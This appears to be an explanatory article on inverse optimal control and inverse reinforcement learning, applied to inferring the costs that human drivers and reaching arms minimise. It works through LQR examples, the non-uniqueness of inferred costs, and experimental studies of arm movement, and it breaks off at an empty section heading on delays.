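# Inferring what a brain is controlling for: inverse optimal control from behaviour and neural data

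## Controllers, objectives and the inverse problem

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for inferring an objective from behaviour. Suppose an observer films a car as its driver keeps it in its lane on a straight road, and logs every turn of the steering wheel. The driver is probably trying both to hold her distance from the edge of the lane and to steer smoothly. The methods are used to estimate how much weight she gives each goal.

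In control theory, the car is the *plant*, the physical system being controlled. The *controller* is whatever turns sensed or estimated states into actions on the plant, which here is the driver or some part of her nervous system. Turning the wheel moves the car, which changes what she sees and therefore how she turns the wheel next, forming a *closed loop*. Her *policy* is the rule that gives a steering action, or the probabilities of several, for each state of the car. If her steering correction is proportional to the car's offset from the lane centre, the policy is linear and a single number, the *feedback gain*, describes it. The *cost function*, or objective, is the quantity that the observer models her as minimising over time. A *reward function* is a cost function with its sign reversed.

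A stripped-down version of the problem has a one-line solution. Let e be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and let u be the sideways speed that the driver gives the car through the wheel. (Real steering acts through the car's heading, which this version ignores.) Suppose that she minimises the total over time of

e² + λu²

where λ sets the price of steering relative to the price of being off centre. The best policy is then u = −e/√λ, a linear rule with gain 1/√λ. *Design of A Two-point Steering Path Planner Using Geometric Control* (2019) arrives at this rule for part of an automated car's steering, where λ is the designer's choice and a larger value buys the passengers a more comfortable ride. With λ = 0.25 the gain is 2, and an offset shrinks to about a third of its size in half a second. With λ = 4 the gain is 0.5 and the same correction takes two seconds.

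Predicting the steering from λ is the *forward problem*. The *inverse problem* is to infer λ from the steering. The observer measures a gain k and concludes that λ = 1/k². A driver who corrects with a gain of 0.5 behaves as if steering effort were weighted four times as heavily as error, in these units. The calculation is this simple only because the observer assumed that the cost function has two terms, both squared. If other terms are allowed, several different cost functions can produce the same steering.

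Researchers who frame the problem in terms of rewards and sequential decisions call it *inverse reinforcement learning*. Others distinguish this from inverse optimal control by method. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses "inverse optimal control" for methods that assume the observed motion is optimal and find the weights of its cost. It uses "inverse reinforcement learning" for methods that put a probability distribution over possible trajectories and look for the cost that makes the observed ones most likely. The distinction is not firm, since some versions of inverse optimal control are also probabilistic.

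### The linear-quadratic regulator, noise and beliefs

Most of the field's models are larger versions of the lane example. The state becomes a list of numbers, x, which for the car might hold the lateral offset and the heading angle. The actions become a list u. The plant moves from one time step to the next by x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where the matrix A describes what the car does when left alone and B describes what steering does to it. The cost is the sum over time steps of

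x'Qx + u'Ru

in which the prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each term comes out as a single number. The diagonal entries of Q set the price of a squared deviation in each state variable, and its off-diagonal entries set prices on combinations, such as being left of centre while also pointing left. R does the same for actions, and every action must cost something. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the controller that minimises this sum. Its policy is u = −Lx, where L is now a matrix of feedback gains.

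To find the gains, we work backwards from the *cost-to-go*, the total cost still to come from a given state if the controller acts optimally from there on. This is the value function with the sign reversed. The best action minimises the immediate cost plus the cost-to-go of the state it leads to. For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the cost-to-go is also quadratic, with a matrix V that satisfies the Riccati equation. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), a review of models of the neural control of movement, gives the continuous-time gain as R⁻¹B'V. In the lane example, V is √λ and R is λ, which recovers the gain of 1/√λ.

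Nash and Cole, in *Development of a novel model of driver-vehicle steering control incorporating sensory dynamics*, propose the same kind of cost as a hypothesis about people. Their model driver minimises the squared distance from a target path plus a weight times the squared steering input. They had no driving data, so they fitted the weight, along with seven other parameters for noise, delays and muscle dynamics, to data from pilots who tracked a pitch angle in a flight simulator. The model accounted for more than 90% of the variance of the control signal in seven of eight trials, and one set of parameters for all the trials did almost as well as a separate set for each. These results somewhat overstate the model's fit, because Nash and Cole reconstructed the pilots' signals from an earlier fitted model, which had already removed the noise. They also tested all eight parameters together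 and did not check the weight separately.

Nash and Cole needed the noise and delay parameters because no driver knows the exact state of her car. She glimpses the road and senses acceleration through her inner ear, but both signals are noisy and late, so she has to work from an estimate. When the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the best estimator is the Kalman filter. It predicts the next state from the last estimate and the last action, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the actual and expected sensory input. The prediction requires an *internal model*, the driver's assumptions about how the car, the world and her own body behave. The result is a *belief*, a probability distribution over states she cannot observe directly, with a best guess x̂ and a spread. *Linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control combines this filter with the regulator,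 and the policy becomes u = −Lx̂.

In standard LQG control, the filter and the controller can be computed separately. Fog makes a driver trust her eyes less, which changes the filter, but for a given estimate she steers as she would on a clear day. This separation doesn't hold for human movement, because movement noise grows with the size of the motor command and the uncertainty of a sensory signal grows with the signal. The size of a correction therefore affects how well a person can control or estimate what follows. The control gains and the filter then depend on each other, and the usual approach is to compute them in alternation until they converge. The general problem of acting on noisy, incomplete observations of a changing state is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Most POMDPs are intractable, and LQG is one of the few with an exact solution, which largely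 explains its popularity.

### Why neuroscience took up optimal feedback control

When people reach repeatedly for the same target, they reliably hit it, but their joints rarely repeat the same motion. If the hand is knocked, it heads for the target rather than returning to its original path. This fits poorly with older models of movement, in which a planning stage picked one desired trajectory and an execution stage tracked it. In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan proposed that the nervous system uses feedback chosen to minimise a combination of error and effort, and that it corrects only the deviations that matter to the task, with no desired trajectory to return to.

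Todorov and Jordan gave the mathematics in a companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. They defined a deviation as redundant if it leaves the optimal cost-to-go unchanged. For a broad class of systems, they showed that the change in cost-to-go and the size of the optimal correction both depend on the gradient of the cost-to-go at the deviated state. Where that gradient is zero, the deviation is harmless and the optimal controller leaves it alone. Correcting it would bring no benefit and would add effort and noise, since motor noise grows with the command.

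In one simulation, two point masses started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. Under the optimal controller, the masses always ended close together, but their meeting place varied widely from trial to trial. When the task was instead to bring the midpoint between them to zero, the midpoint stayed steady and the gap varied.

People can correct errors that their cost function does not penalise directly, so the converse of this principle does not always hold. If the driver's cost function penalises only lateral offset and steering, she will still correct a heading error, because it turns into an offset within a second or two. The cost-to-go includes the future costs that the dynamics will produce, so her feedback gains depend on both her cost function and the car's dynamics. Separating the two is a large part of the inverse problem.

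Todorov and Jordan's human evidence came partly from drawing-like tasks. In one, eight subjects either moved a hand through a sequence of six targets or traced a smooth curve. If the nervous system tracks a planned path in both cases, variability should have a similar profile along both paths. If it corrects only errors that affect the task, the hand should stray more between targets. The difference between the largest and smallest variance along the path, divided by the mean, was 2.10 for separate targets and 1.43 for curves. For a related experiment comparing 5 targets with 21, Todorov and Jordan built controllers that tracked each condition's average path as well as possible. These controllers reproduced a difference in overall variability but not the change in its profile. The results are good evidence that the nervous system corrected errors selectively in these tasks rather than following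 a fixed desired trajectory.

It is much weaker evidence about the cost itself, which Todorov and Jordan chose by hand. They set the weight on effort at 0.002 in most simulations, low enough that the movements did not fall unrealistically short, and at a hundredth of that for a heavier simulated arm. They chose the weights on stopping by rough orders of magnitude and tuned the noise until the overall variability resembled people's. This was normal practice and largely still is. Researchers assume a cost, compute the optimal controller and compare its movements with real ones. Almani and colleagues still describe the cost in such models as user-defined, and they list finding a single cost that covers a wide range of movements among the field's unsolved problems. Inverse methods try to estimate the cost instead of assuming it.

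### The agent's problem and the experimenter's problem

In the lane example, the driver and the experimenter are uncertain about different things. The driver has to act well despite noisy senses, while the experimenter has to infer the driver's cost function from a record of the car's path, without knowing what she saw or where she believed the car to be. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) builds a method around this distinction.

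The method starts with trial values for the unknown entries of Q and R. The experimenter solves the agent's problem for those values, which yields a filter and a set of gains, and then works out how the true state and the agent's estimate should evolve together. The experimenter can't observe the estimate, so they maintain a probability distribution over it and update that distribution with each newly recorded position. This is necessary because a driver can steer differently at two moments when the car is in the same place, if what she saw a second earlier left her with different estimates. At every step the calculation also gives the probability of the next recorded position. The product of these probabilities over the whole recording is the likelihood of the trial values, and a numerical search looks for the values with the highest likelihood. The method also works when the recording is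 partial, as when a tracking system captures position but not velocity.

Schultheis and colleagues treat nearly everything except the cost function as known, including the dynamics and the noise levels. They argue that sensorimotor researchers often have accurate models of these and understand the cost function least. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but errors in the assumed noise or dynamics can cause errors in the inferred cost function.

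The agent's internal model is a harder case, because it may be wrong without anyone having measured it. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the car sideways at 0.1 metres per second, and the driver, with λ = 4, has not noticed it. She keeps to her rule, u = −e/2, and the car settles 20 cm downwind of the lane centre. Her steering is rational given her own model, which has no wind, but it is not optimal for the real task, since a driver who knew about the wind would steer against it and hold the centre. An observer who assumes that she knows about the wind will instead infer that she prefers to drive 20 cm off centre. Both accounts predict exactly the same steering in that wind, so telling them apart requires a change of conditions or independent evidence of what she believes.

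Todorov and Jordan discuss a study in which a visual distortion made straight reaches look curved while leaving their endpoints in place. Subjects altered their paths to undo about a quarter of the apparent curve. A cost function that covers only the endpoint seems to predict no change, but the prediction depends on how the nervous system explains the discrepancy. The old movement remains best if the nervous system concludes that vision has changed, but a new one may be best if it concludes that the arm now moves differently. On their account, adapted behaviour is optimal for the change that the nervous system believes has happened. The point is fair, but a theory with a free choice of internal model is harder to refute.

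### Three claims about a cost

When a paper reports that people minimise some cost, it may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a controller minimising that cost would move as the person does. The second is that the brain represents the cost, or something derived from it, and uses that to choose actions. The third is that the behaviour exists because learning or evolution favoured movements that kept the cost low. A driver could steer as if λ = 4 because her nervous system weighs effort against error, or because she learned a gain of 0.5 from an instructor and never revised it, and the camera recording would be the same in either case.

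A good fit alone is weak evidence for a cost, because every behaviour is optimal for at least one cost, namely the cost of departing from that behaviour (Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013, *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*). *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* adds that models built on quite different costs can yield similar arm trajectories, so a good fit does not establish which variables the brain represents. A stronger test is to fit the cost in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. Berniker and colleagues had eight people push or pull a handle to steer a cursor towards a target. They fitted each person's cost in a plain version of the task, then added a virtual cliff that dragged the cursor down if it strayed too low, and then random noise as well. The fitted costs predicted the trends. People kept further from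 the edge as the noise grew, and the correlations between predicted and actual cursor paths averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the new settings. But individuals often differed significantly from their own models, in 19 of 32 comparisons in the plain task and in 25 to 29 of 32 in the settings with a cliff. Berniker and colleagues could not tell whether people had used the same sense of effort across the settings.

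*Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012) tests the claim about computation more directly. Subjects moved a cursor with the electrical activity of five wrist muscles, which a computer converted into force. The computer then ignored one muscle, so activating it wasted effort. A controller that was minimising effort online should have stopped using that muscle, but its activity nearly tripled because subjects pushed harder with their usual combination of muscles. It had not fallen after 768 trials. The paper concludes that the brain recalls learned patterns that are good enough. Subjects practised for only about an hour and a half, so the experiment cannot show what weeks of practice would do. It also provides little evidence against the third claim, because a habit or a spinal circuit may have its present form because low-effort movements were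 favoured long ago, even if nothing in the brain calculates effort today.

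## A linear regulator: how many costs fit one behaviour

Any behaviour is optimal under a cost that penalises departures from it, so behaviour can tell an observer something about the cost only if the observer restricts which costs are allowed. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman introduced one such restriction in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the paper that opened the field. He started from a linear plant and a linear feedback law and asked which quadratic costs, if any, the law minimises. He allowed only costs that are never negative and that penalise state and action separately, as in x'Qx + u'Ru. This excludes (u + kx)², which penalises departures from the law u = −kx, because expanding it gives a term in xu.

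### One state variable

Suppose that the driver from the lane example has to reverse with a trailer. Let x be the trailer's angle to the car and u her steering correction, and let the angle change according to

dx/dt = ax + bu

A reversing trailer swings further out by itself, so a is positive. With a = 1, the angle becomes about 2.7 times larger every second the driver does nothing. She follows the rule u = −kx, and the observer wants to find the weights q and r in a cost of qx² + ru², added up over time.

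The cost-to-go here has the form vx² for some number v. Under the best action, the cost that the driver incurs at each instant equals the fall in the cost-to-go, and under any other action it exceeds that fall. The expression

qx² + ru² + 2vx(ax + bu)

therefore has a minimum of zero. Setting its slope with respect to u to zero gives k = bv/r, and setting the minimum itself to zero then gives

q/r = k² − 2ak/b

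In the lane example a was 0 and b was 1, which leaves q/r = k², the earlier result.

With a = b = 1 and a gain of 3, the formula gives q/r = 3. The observer learns only this ratio, because multiplying both weights by ten would multiply the cost of every way of steering by ten and leave the best one unchanged. Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) sets R to the identity matrix, while *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) fixes the sum of R's diagonal entries.

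A gain of 1.5 also straightens the trailer, but the formula gives −0.75, so no cost of Kalman's kind explains it. Starting from an angle of one unit, a driver with a gain of 2 accumulates a total squared error of 0.5 and a total squared effort of 2. With a gain of 1.5, the totals are 1 and 2.25, because she corrects so gently that the angle lingers and she ends up steering more. A gain of 2 is better on both counts, so no pair of non-negative weights can make 1.5 the best choice.

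Kalman stated his condition in terms of frequencies. Suppose that an outside disturbance pushes the trailer back and forth, and compare it with the net push that remains after the driver has responded. For an optimal law, the net push is never larger than the disturbance at any frequency. In the trailer example, the squared ratio of the disturbance to the net push is

1 + (q/r)·b²/(ω² + a²)

where ω is the frequency, so the condition holds exactly when q/r is not negative. A driver with a gain of 3 halves a steady push, and one with a gain of 1.5 doubles it. Brockett, in *Optimal Linear Systems with Polynomial…*, a paper from the 1970s, recalls that the condition attracted attention partly because it agreed to some extent with engineering practice.

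Brockett also found that the conditions for a linear law to be optimal are looser when the cost uses higher powers. If we repeat the trailer calculation with fourth powers, we find that a gain of 1.5 minimises 1.69x⁴ + u⁴ (rounding the first weight). A gain of 3, which minimises 3x² + u², also minimises 135x⁴ + u⁴. So a linear response does not establish that the cost is quadratic, and a gain that no quadratic cost explains may still be optimal for another quite ordinary cost. Random disturbances would help to distinguish the two kinds of cost, because they leave the optimal law for the quadratic cost unchanged but make the law for the quartic cost nonlinear.

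As with the unnoticed crosswind, a false belief can pass for a different cost, and the formula shows by how much. The a and b that determine the driver's gain are the ones she believes in. Suppose that she has never towed a trailer and thinks that it will stay at whatever angle she leaves it, so that a = 0. If her gain is 3, she must have q/r = 9. An observer who assumes that she knows the true value, a = 1, will infer q/r = 3 and conclude that she cares a third as much about the angle as she does. With b = 1, every pair of a believed a and a ratio q/r that satisfies

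q/r = 9 − 6a

produces the same steering. The pairs come apart if she learns the truth. A driver with q/r = 9 would then raise her gain to 1 + √10, or about 4.2, whereas one who had q/r = 3 and understood the trailer all along would stay at 3. Some methods for foraging and navigation tasks try to estimate such beliefs along with the rewards.

### Position and velocity

With one state variable and correct beliefs, the quadratic cost is unique up to scale. This stops being true as soon as there are two. Suppose that a person moves a cursor with a joystick that sets its acceleration, u. Let x1 be the cursor's position relative to a target and x2 its velocity, so that dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = u. Engineers call this plant a *double integrator*. The person follows the law u = −x1 − 2x2. With the weight on u² set to 1, the law is optimal for

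x1² + 2x2² + 2c·x1x2 + u²

for every value of c between −√2 and √2. Beyond those limits the cost would be negative for some combinations of position and velocity.

The term in c makes no difference because x1x2 is the rate of change of x1²/2. Over a whole movement, 2c·x1x2 therefore adds up to c times the change in x1². The cursor ends at the target, where x1 is zero, so the total is −c times the squared starting distance, which no action can change.

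Three of these costs produce the same movements but seem to describe quite different goals. At c = 0, the cost penalises distance and speed separately. At c = √2, it becomes (x1 + √2·x2)² + u², and an observer might conclude that the person is trying to approach the target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. At c = −√2, it becomes (x1 − √2·x2)² + u², as if the person wanted to move away from the target at a speed proportional to their distance from it.

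This is *potential shaping*, and Yu and colleagues give the general form for linear plants. For any symmetric matrix S with SB = 0 and any number τ, adding τ(A'S + SA) to Q and subtracting τS from the weights on the final state changes the total cost by −τ·x'Sx, evaluated at the starting state, whatever the controller does. Because SB = 0, x'Sx depends only on parts of the state that the action does not push directly. For the cursor, this includes position but not velocity. The trailer has no such part, which is why its cost was unique. If the observer also allowed products of state and action in the cost, even the trailer would have a family of equivalent costs.

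Li and colleagues count the free parameters. With n state variables, m independent actions and R known, the equivalent matrices Q form a set of dimension

(n − m)(n − m + 1)/2

That is one for the cursor, six for a cart that balances a pole (four state variables and one action), and ten for a simple planar arm model with six state variables and two actions. Requiring costs to be non-negative limits each parameter's range and occasionally leaves only one answer. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, prove that for controllers that run indefinitely in discrete time, Q is always unique when there are as many independent actions as state variables. When there are fewer, Q is never unique if the true Q assigns a positive cost to every possible deviation.

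A common solution is to assume that Q is diagonal. For the cursor, this forces c = 0 and gives a single answer, but that answer comes from the assumption, not the data. The choice can affect conclusions that a psychologist would care about. In a three-variable example from Li and colleagues, the true weights on the squared state variables are 4, 2 and 3, but equivalent costs have weights ranging from roughly 4, 3.5 and 1.5 to 4, 1 and 4. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the controller puts more weight on the second variable or the third.

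Noise makes it easy to miss that many costs fit the same behaviour. When Li and colleagues added noise to the feedback gains in this example, their method recovered weights of about 4.0, 2.4 and 2.6. The recovered cost reproduced the original trajectories closely, with a state error of at most 0.03. But the estimate almost exactly matches another member of the equivalent family, so most of the error in the weights lies along a direction that behaviour does not constrain. Zhang and Ringh therefore concentrate on the gain. Their estimator's gain converges to the true one as the number of recorded trajectories grows, even when its cost does not.

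### Rewards and noisy choices

Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity in a simpler form. Suppose an agent moves between discrete states and discounts future reward by a factor γ per step. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s'. In the discounted sum along a path, the Φ of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that term, so the best policy does not change.

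Behaviour constrains the cost much less than this when an agent always takes the best action. Its choices show which action is best in each state but not by how much, so the cost can change in many ways without affecting behaviour, as long as the same actions stay best. A *softmax* agent's choices are more informative because it picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their values. How often it picks the second-best action shows how much worse that action is.

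Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and let V(s) be the softmax agent's value function. The logarithm of π(a|s) equals the value of the action minus V(s), and the value of the action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

where E stands for the average over the states that might come next. An observer with enough data knows π, and we have assumed that γ and the dynamics are known too. V remains free. Any function put in its place yields a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. There is one free number per state, and changing it is potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) established the classical version of this result in econometrics, and Haoyang Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied it for inverse reinforcement learning.

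Econometricians describe an agent that always takes the best action but receives random bonuses that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when these bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with the right mean and spread, the agent's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of the softmax agent. No amount of choice data can therefore distinguish random errors from preferences that the observer has missed.

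To make V unique, economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, for example that a customer who buys nothing gets zero. The equation for that action then determines V, and V determines all the other rewards. As with a diagonal Q, the unique answer is correct only if the assumption holds, and it may not, since buying nothing may be more unpleasant in some states than in others.

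The scale of the reward is also uncertain. An agent with rewards twice as large and twice as much randomness in its choices would behave identically. Kang fixes the randomness at a standard value, but the ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the observer does not know how rational the agent is.

More data improves only the part of the estimate that behaviour constrains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, when the error in each direction is weighted by how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move that way from their best values. In a direction where the fit does not worsen at all, such as a shaping direction, an error of any size counts as zero.

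### Deadlines and unknown plants

So far the observer has known the plant. If the plant is unknown and the controller runs indefinitely, even the trailer's cost is uncertain. Suppose the gain is 3 and the observer sees the angle shrink at a rate of 2 per second. This establishes only that a − 3b = −2. The values a = 1 and b = 1 satisfy this equation and give q/r = 3, but a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 also satisfy it and give q/r = 15.

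A deadline can resolve this, because the optimal gain then changes over time. If the driver has to stop at a fixed moment and there is no penalty on the final angle, steering matters less as that moment approaches, and her gain falls from 3 to zero. The angle shrinks at the rate bk(t) − a, and measuring this rate at two different gains is enough to work out both a and b. Yu and colleagues prove that the same idea works for larger plants, provided the gain varies over time and, if there are several actions, varies in every direction in the space of actions.

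In principle the gain's path also helps with false beliefs. For the trailer it satisfies

−dk/dt = 2ak − bk² + bq/r

where a and b are again the values that the driver believes in. The three coefficients on the right determine her two beliefs and the ratio of her weights. A constant gain sets the left side to zero, which collapses the three into the single equation that made belief and cost interchangeable.

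In practice the useful part of the record may be very short. With a = b = 1 and q/r = 3, the gain stays within about 1% of its long-run value until 1.5 seconds before the deadline. If the driver has five seconds, the trailer's angle has by then fallen to less than a thousandth of its starting value, so the gain becomes informative only when the movement is too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

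Yu and colleagues propose three indices for detecting such problems. The first measures how thoroughly the recorded movements cover the possible states throughout the task, and in this example it would be tiny. The second measures how much the gain varies, and the third measures how strongly a change in the cost would show up as a violation of optimality. Their error bounds loosen quickly as any of the three indices approaches zero. When the gain varies too little, they suggest analysing only the interval in which it varies, or combining trajectories with different time limits or final costs.

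Their guarantee of a unique answer also assumes that the weights of the final cost are a known multiple of those in Q. This matters because potential shaping with a deadline moves cost between the movement and its end. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that if R is known and the actions can steer the plant to any state, knowing either Q or the final cost makes the other unique. If both are unknown, the problem generally has no unique solution.

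A large difference in one weight can be offset by a difference in another. In another example from Li and colleagues, a cost that puts no weight on the square of one state variable gives the same controller as a cost that puts a weight of 32 on it and 8 less weight on the variable's final value. Paying people for final accuracy may not resolve this ambiguity, because they may also care about where they end up for reasons other than the payment.

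Jean and Maslovskaya (2024), in *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case*, consider movements with fixed start and end points and allow products of state and action in the cost. They choose one standard cost to represent each family of equivalent costs. For plants that do not change over time, they show that the movements determine this standard cost up to scale in all but exceptional cases, though it need not be the cost the person actually has.

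The exceptions are problems that split into independent parts. If the driver steers with one hand and adjusts the radio with the other, and neither task affects the other, doubling every cost that concerns the radio would not change how she does either. Her behaviour therefore cannot show which task matters more to her unless the two compete for something, such as her attention. Fixing R in advance hides this ambiguity, because it means choosing how effort in one task compares with effort in the other.

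### Changing the problem

Many engineered controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Their gain is constant because they always plan the same number of steps ahead, so an observer can't use changes in the gain to infer the cost. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, show that a linear law with m actions and n state variables can determine at most mn parameters of the cost. Once the observer has seen actions at enough different states to work out the law, further observations provide no more information about the cost.

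An inferred cost can still be useful when it is not unique. Jin and colleagues simulated a controller with two state variables and one action that planned ten steps ahead, then inferred Q from eight pairs of states and actions. Q had three unknown entries, one more than their own bound allows, so they could not expect to recover it exactly, and their estimate was off by about 11% of the size of the true matrix. They used this estimate to predict what the controller would do if it planned only four or two steps ahead. The average error in the predicted action was 0.16 for four steps and 0.38 for two. A rule fitted directly to the actions, without inferring a cost, had errors of 0.70 and 1.86 because it could not adapt to the new horizon. This is a good argument for inferring costs, although the plant stayed the same and the true controller was of the assumed type.

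Costs that are equivalent for one plant can predict different behaviour if the plant changes. Suppose the experimenter reprograms the cursor so that it also drifts away from the target, with dx1/dt = x2 + 0.5x1. The product x1x2, which used to equal the rate of change of x1²/2, now equals that rate minus 0.5x1², so the term 2c·x1x2 effectively takes c away from the weight on squared position. People with different values of c, who were indistinguishable before, should settle on different gains once they have learned the new dynamics.

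| Value of c | Gains on position and velocity, original cursor | Gains with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.91 and 2.41 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2.56 and 2.67 |
| −1 | 1 and 2 | 2.99 and 2.83 |

Not every change of plant will separate the costs. Making the cursor heavier or adding drag alters how the action affects velocity, but velocity is still the rate of change of position, so the term in c still cancels and all the costs would predict the same new gains. To separate two costs, an experimenter has to break the particular relationship that makes them equivalent.

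The same holds for rewards. A bonus of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) that depends on the state the agent reaches leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged under any dynamics. But observers often write rewards as functions of only the state and the action. The bonus then contains the average of Φ over the next states under the old dynamics, so it no longer cancels when the dynamics change.

As an extreme case, we can set V to zero everywhere in the softmax equation, which leaves r(s, a) = log π(a|s). This reward fits the original behaviour perfectly. It also gives every state a value of zero under any dynamics, so the agent's choices don't depend on where its actions lead, and it repeats its old policy in any new environment. The subjects who kept activating a disconnected wrist muscle behaved roughly as an agent with this reward would.

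## Reaching with the arm: smoothness, energy and the cost of time

When a person reaches from one point on a table to another, the hand follows a nearly straight path and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve. Researchers have proposed many cost functions that would produce this movement. The *minimum-jerk* model minimises the total squared jerk of the hand, where jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. The *minimum-torque-change* model minimises the total squared rate of change of the torques (turning forces) at the joints. The *minimum-variance* model uses the motor command that makes the hand's final position vary least across reaches. Energy models minimise mechanical work.

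These are quite different goals, but a reach between two fixed points gives them little room to differ. The start, the end and the duration are all given, and the hand is at rest at both ends. Suppose that the hand has to travel 30 cm in a straight line. If it minimises squared jerk, the distance it has covered after a fraction s of the movement time is

30(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

and if it minimises squared acceleration, the distance is

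30(3s² − 2s³)

The two positions never differ by more than 1.6 cm. Peak speed distinguishes the two costs better, at 1.9 times the average speed under the first and 1.5 times under the second. But the minimum-torque-change and minimum-variance models also predict nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speeds. All three of the best-known costs are consistent with the observed reaches, given how much people's reaches vary and how rough models of the arm are.

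### Reaching for a bar

One remedy is to let people choose exactly where to reach. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), Bastien Berret and three colleagues replaced the target point with a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall. Twenty people looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip, at any height they liked. Each made 20 movements from each of five starting postures. Different costs lead to different heights, so the height a person touches is evidence about the cost. Eighteen of the 20 kept to a preferred region of the bar for each posture.

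Berret and colleagues took eight costs from the literature: the jerk of the hand, the jerk and acceleration of the joint angles, torque, torque change, mechanical energy, the neural input to the muscles, and a "geodesic" cost that favours the shortest path when kinetic energy defines distance. They assumed that people minimise a weighted sum of these costs, with non-negative weights, and searched for the weights using *bi-level* optimisation.

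The inner loop takes one set of weights and computes the best movement from each of the five postures, using a two-joint model of the arm and the measured duration. It leaves the height of the end point free, so the weights determine where the simulated finger lands. The outer loop compares the five simulated paths with the person's average paths, scores the weights by the errors in position and curvature, and updates them. The cycle repeats until the score stops improving, which took a few hundred rounds. Each round can take minutes because changing the weights requires solving all the control problems again. The search can also settle on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Berret and colleagues restarted it from different initial guesses and got fairly stable answers.

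The total cost was mostly mechanical energy (about 40% on average) and smoothness of the joint angles (about 35%). Fifteen people clearly fitted this pattern. For the two people who had touched the bar erratically, the method returned no energy term. Berret and colleagues took this as evidence that the method could detect a different objective, but the fits for these two were among the worst of the 20, so it may only mean that no mixture of the eight costs described their movements.

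To compare the mixture with single costs, Berret and colleagues used the same mixture for everyone, with energy and joint acceleration weighted 10 to 1. Joint smoothness alone best predicted where people touched the bar, with an average error of about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture, 11 cm for energy and 23 cm for neural effort. The mixture was better at predicting the shape of the path. From two of the postures, people's fingers tended to pass slightly above the straight line to the end point. Joint smoothness predicted a strong bow below the line and energy too strong a bow above it, while the mixture predicted a path between the two, close to the observed one.

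The case for the mixture therefore depends on how much the path counts relative to the end point, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two movements. A second measure, which gave less weight to features that vary from trial to trial, led to the same conclusion. A more serious problem is that Berret and colleagues tested the 10-to-1 ratio on the same movements they had used to derive it. The mixture also predicted reaches to fixed points accurately, but most costs do well on that task.

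The end point is also less informative than it appears, because for each posture the cost stayed within 10% of its minimum along a stretch of the bar. A person content with a nearly optimal movement could touch the bar anywhere in that stretch, and small errors in the arm model could move the predicted optimum a long way along it.

### The price of a miss

The costs in the bar task mostly concern the body, but a reach can also miss its target. In *The Loss Function of Sensorimotor Learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert measured how heavily people penalise misses of different sizes. They controlled the distribution of errors that people experienced and made it skewed, because the best place to aim then depends on how errors of different sizes are penalised.

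Suppose a disturbance pushes a shot 1 cm to the left on four trials out of five and 4 cm to the right on the fifth. A person who minimises squared error should not correct, since the pushes average zero. A person who minimises absolute error should aim 1 cm to the right, which makes four shots perfect and the fifth miss by 5 cm. Körding and Wolpert looked at where people settled under such distributions and concluded that the penalty for an error grows roughly with its square when the error is small and more slowly when it is large. The quadratic penalties in most control models are therefore a good approximation near the target but too large for rare large misses.

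This conclusion assumes that people correct as much as they want to. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, found that the automatic adjustments people make after seeing an error grew with the error only up to about 6 degrees. They attribute the ceiling to a limit on how much the motor system can correct at once. If such a limit applied in Körding and Wolpert's task, large errors would seem to matter little to people even if they minded them a great deal.

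A reluctance to move can also distort the estimate. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (2017), participants' only explicit goal was to end close to the target, but a cost on error alone did not explain how they corrected for a disturbance. The model also had to include a cost for moving away from where the disturbance had left them, perhaps because an unplanned adjustment takes effort.

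### How to price a delay

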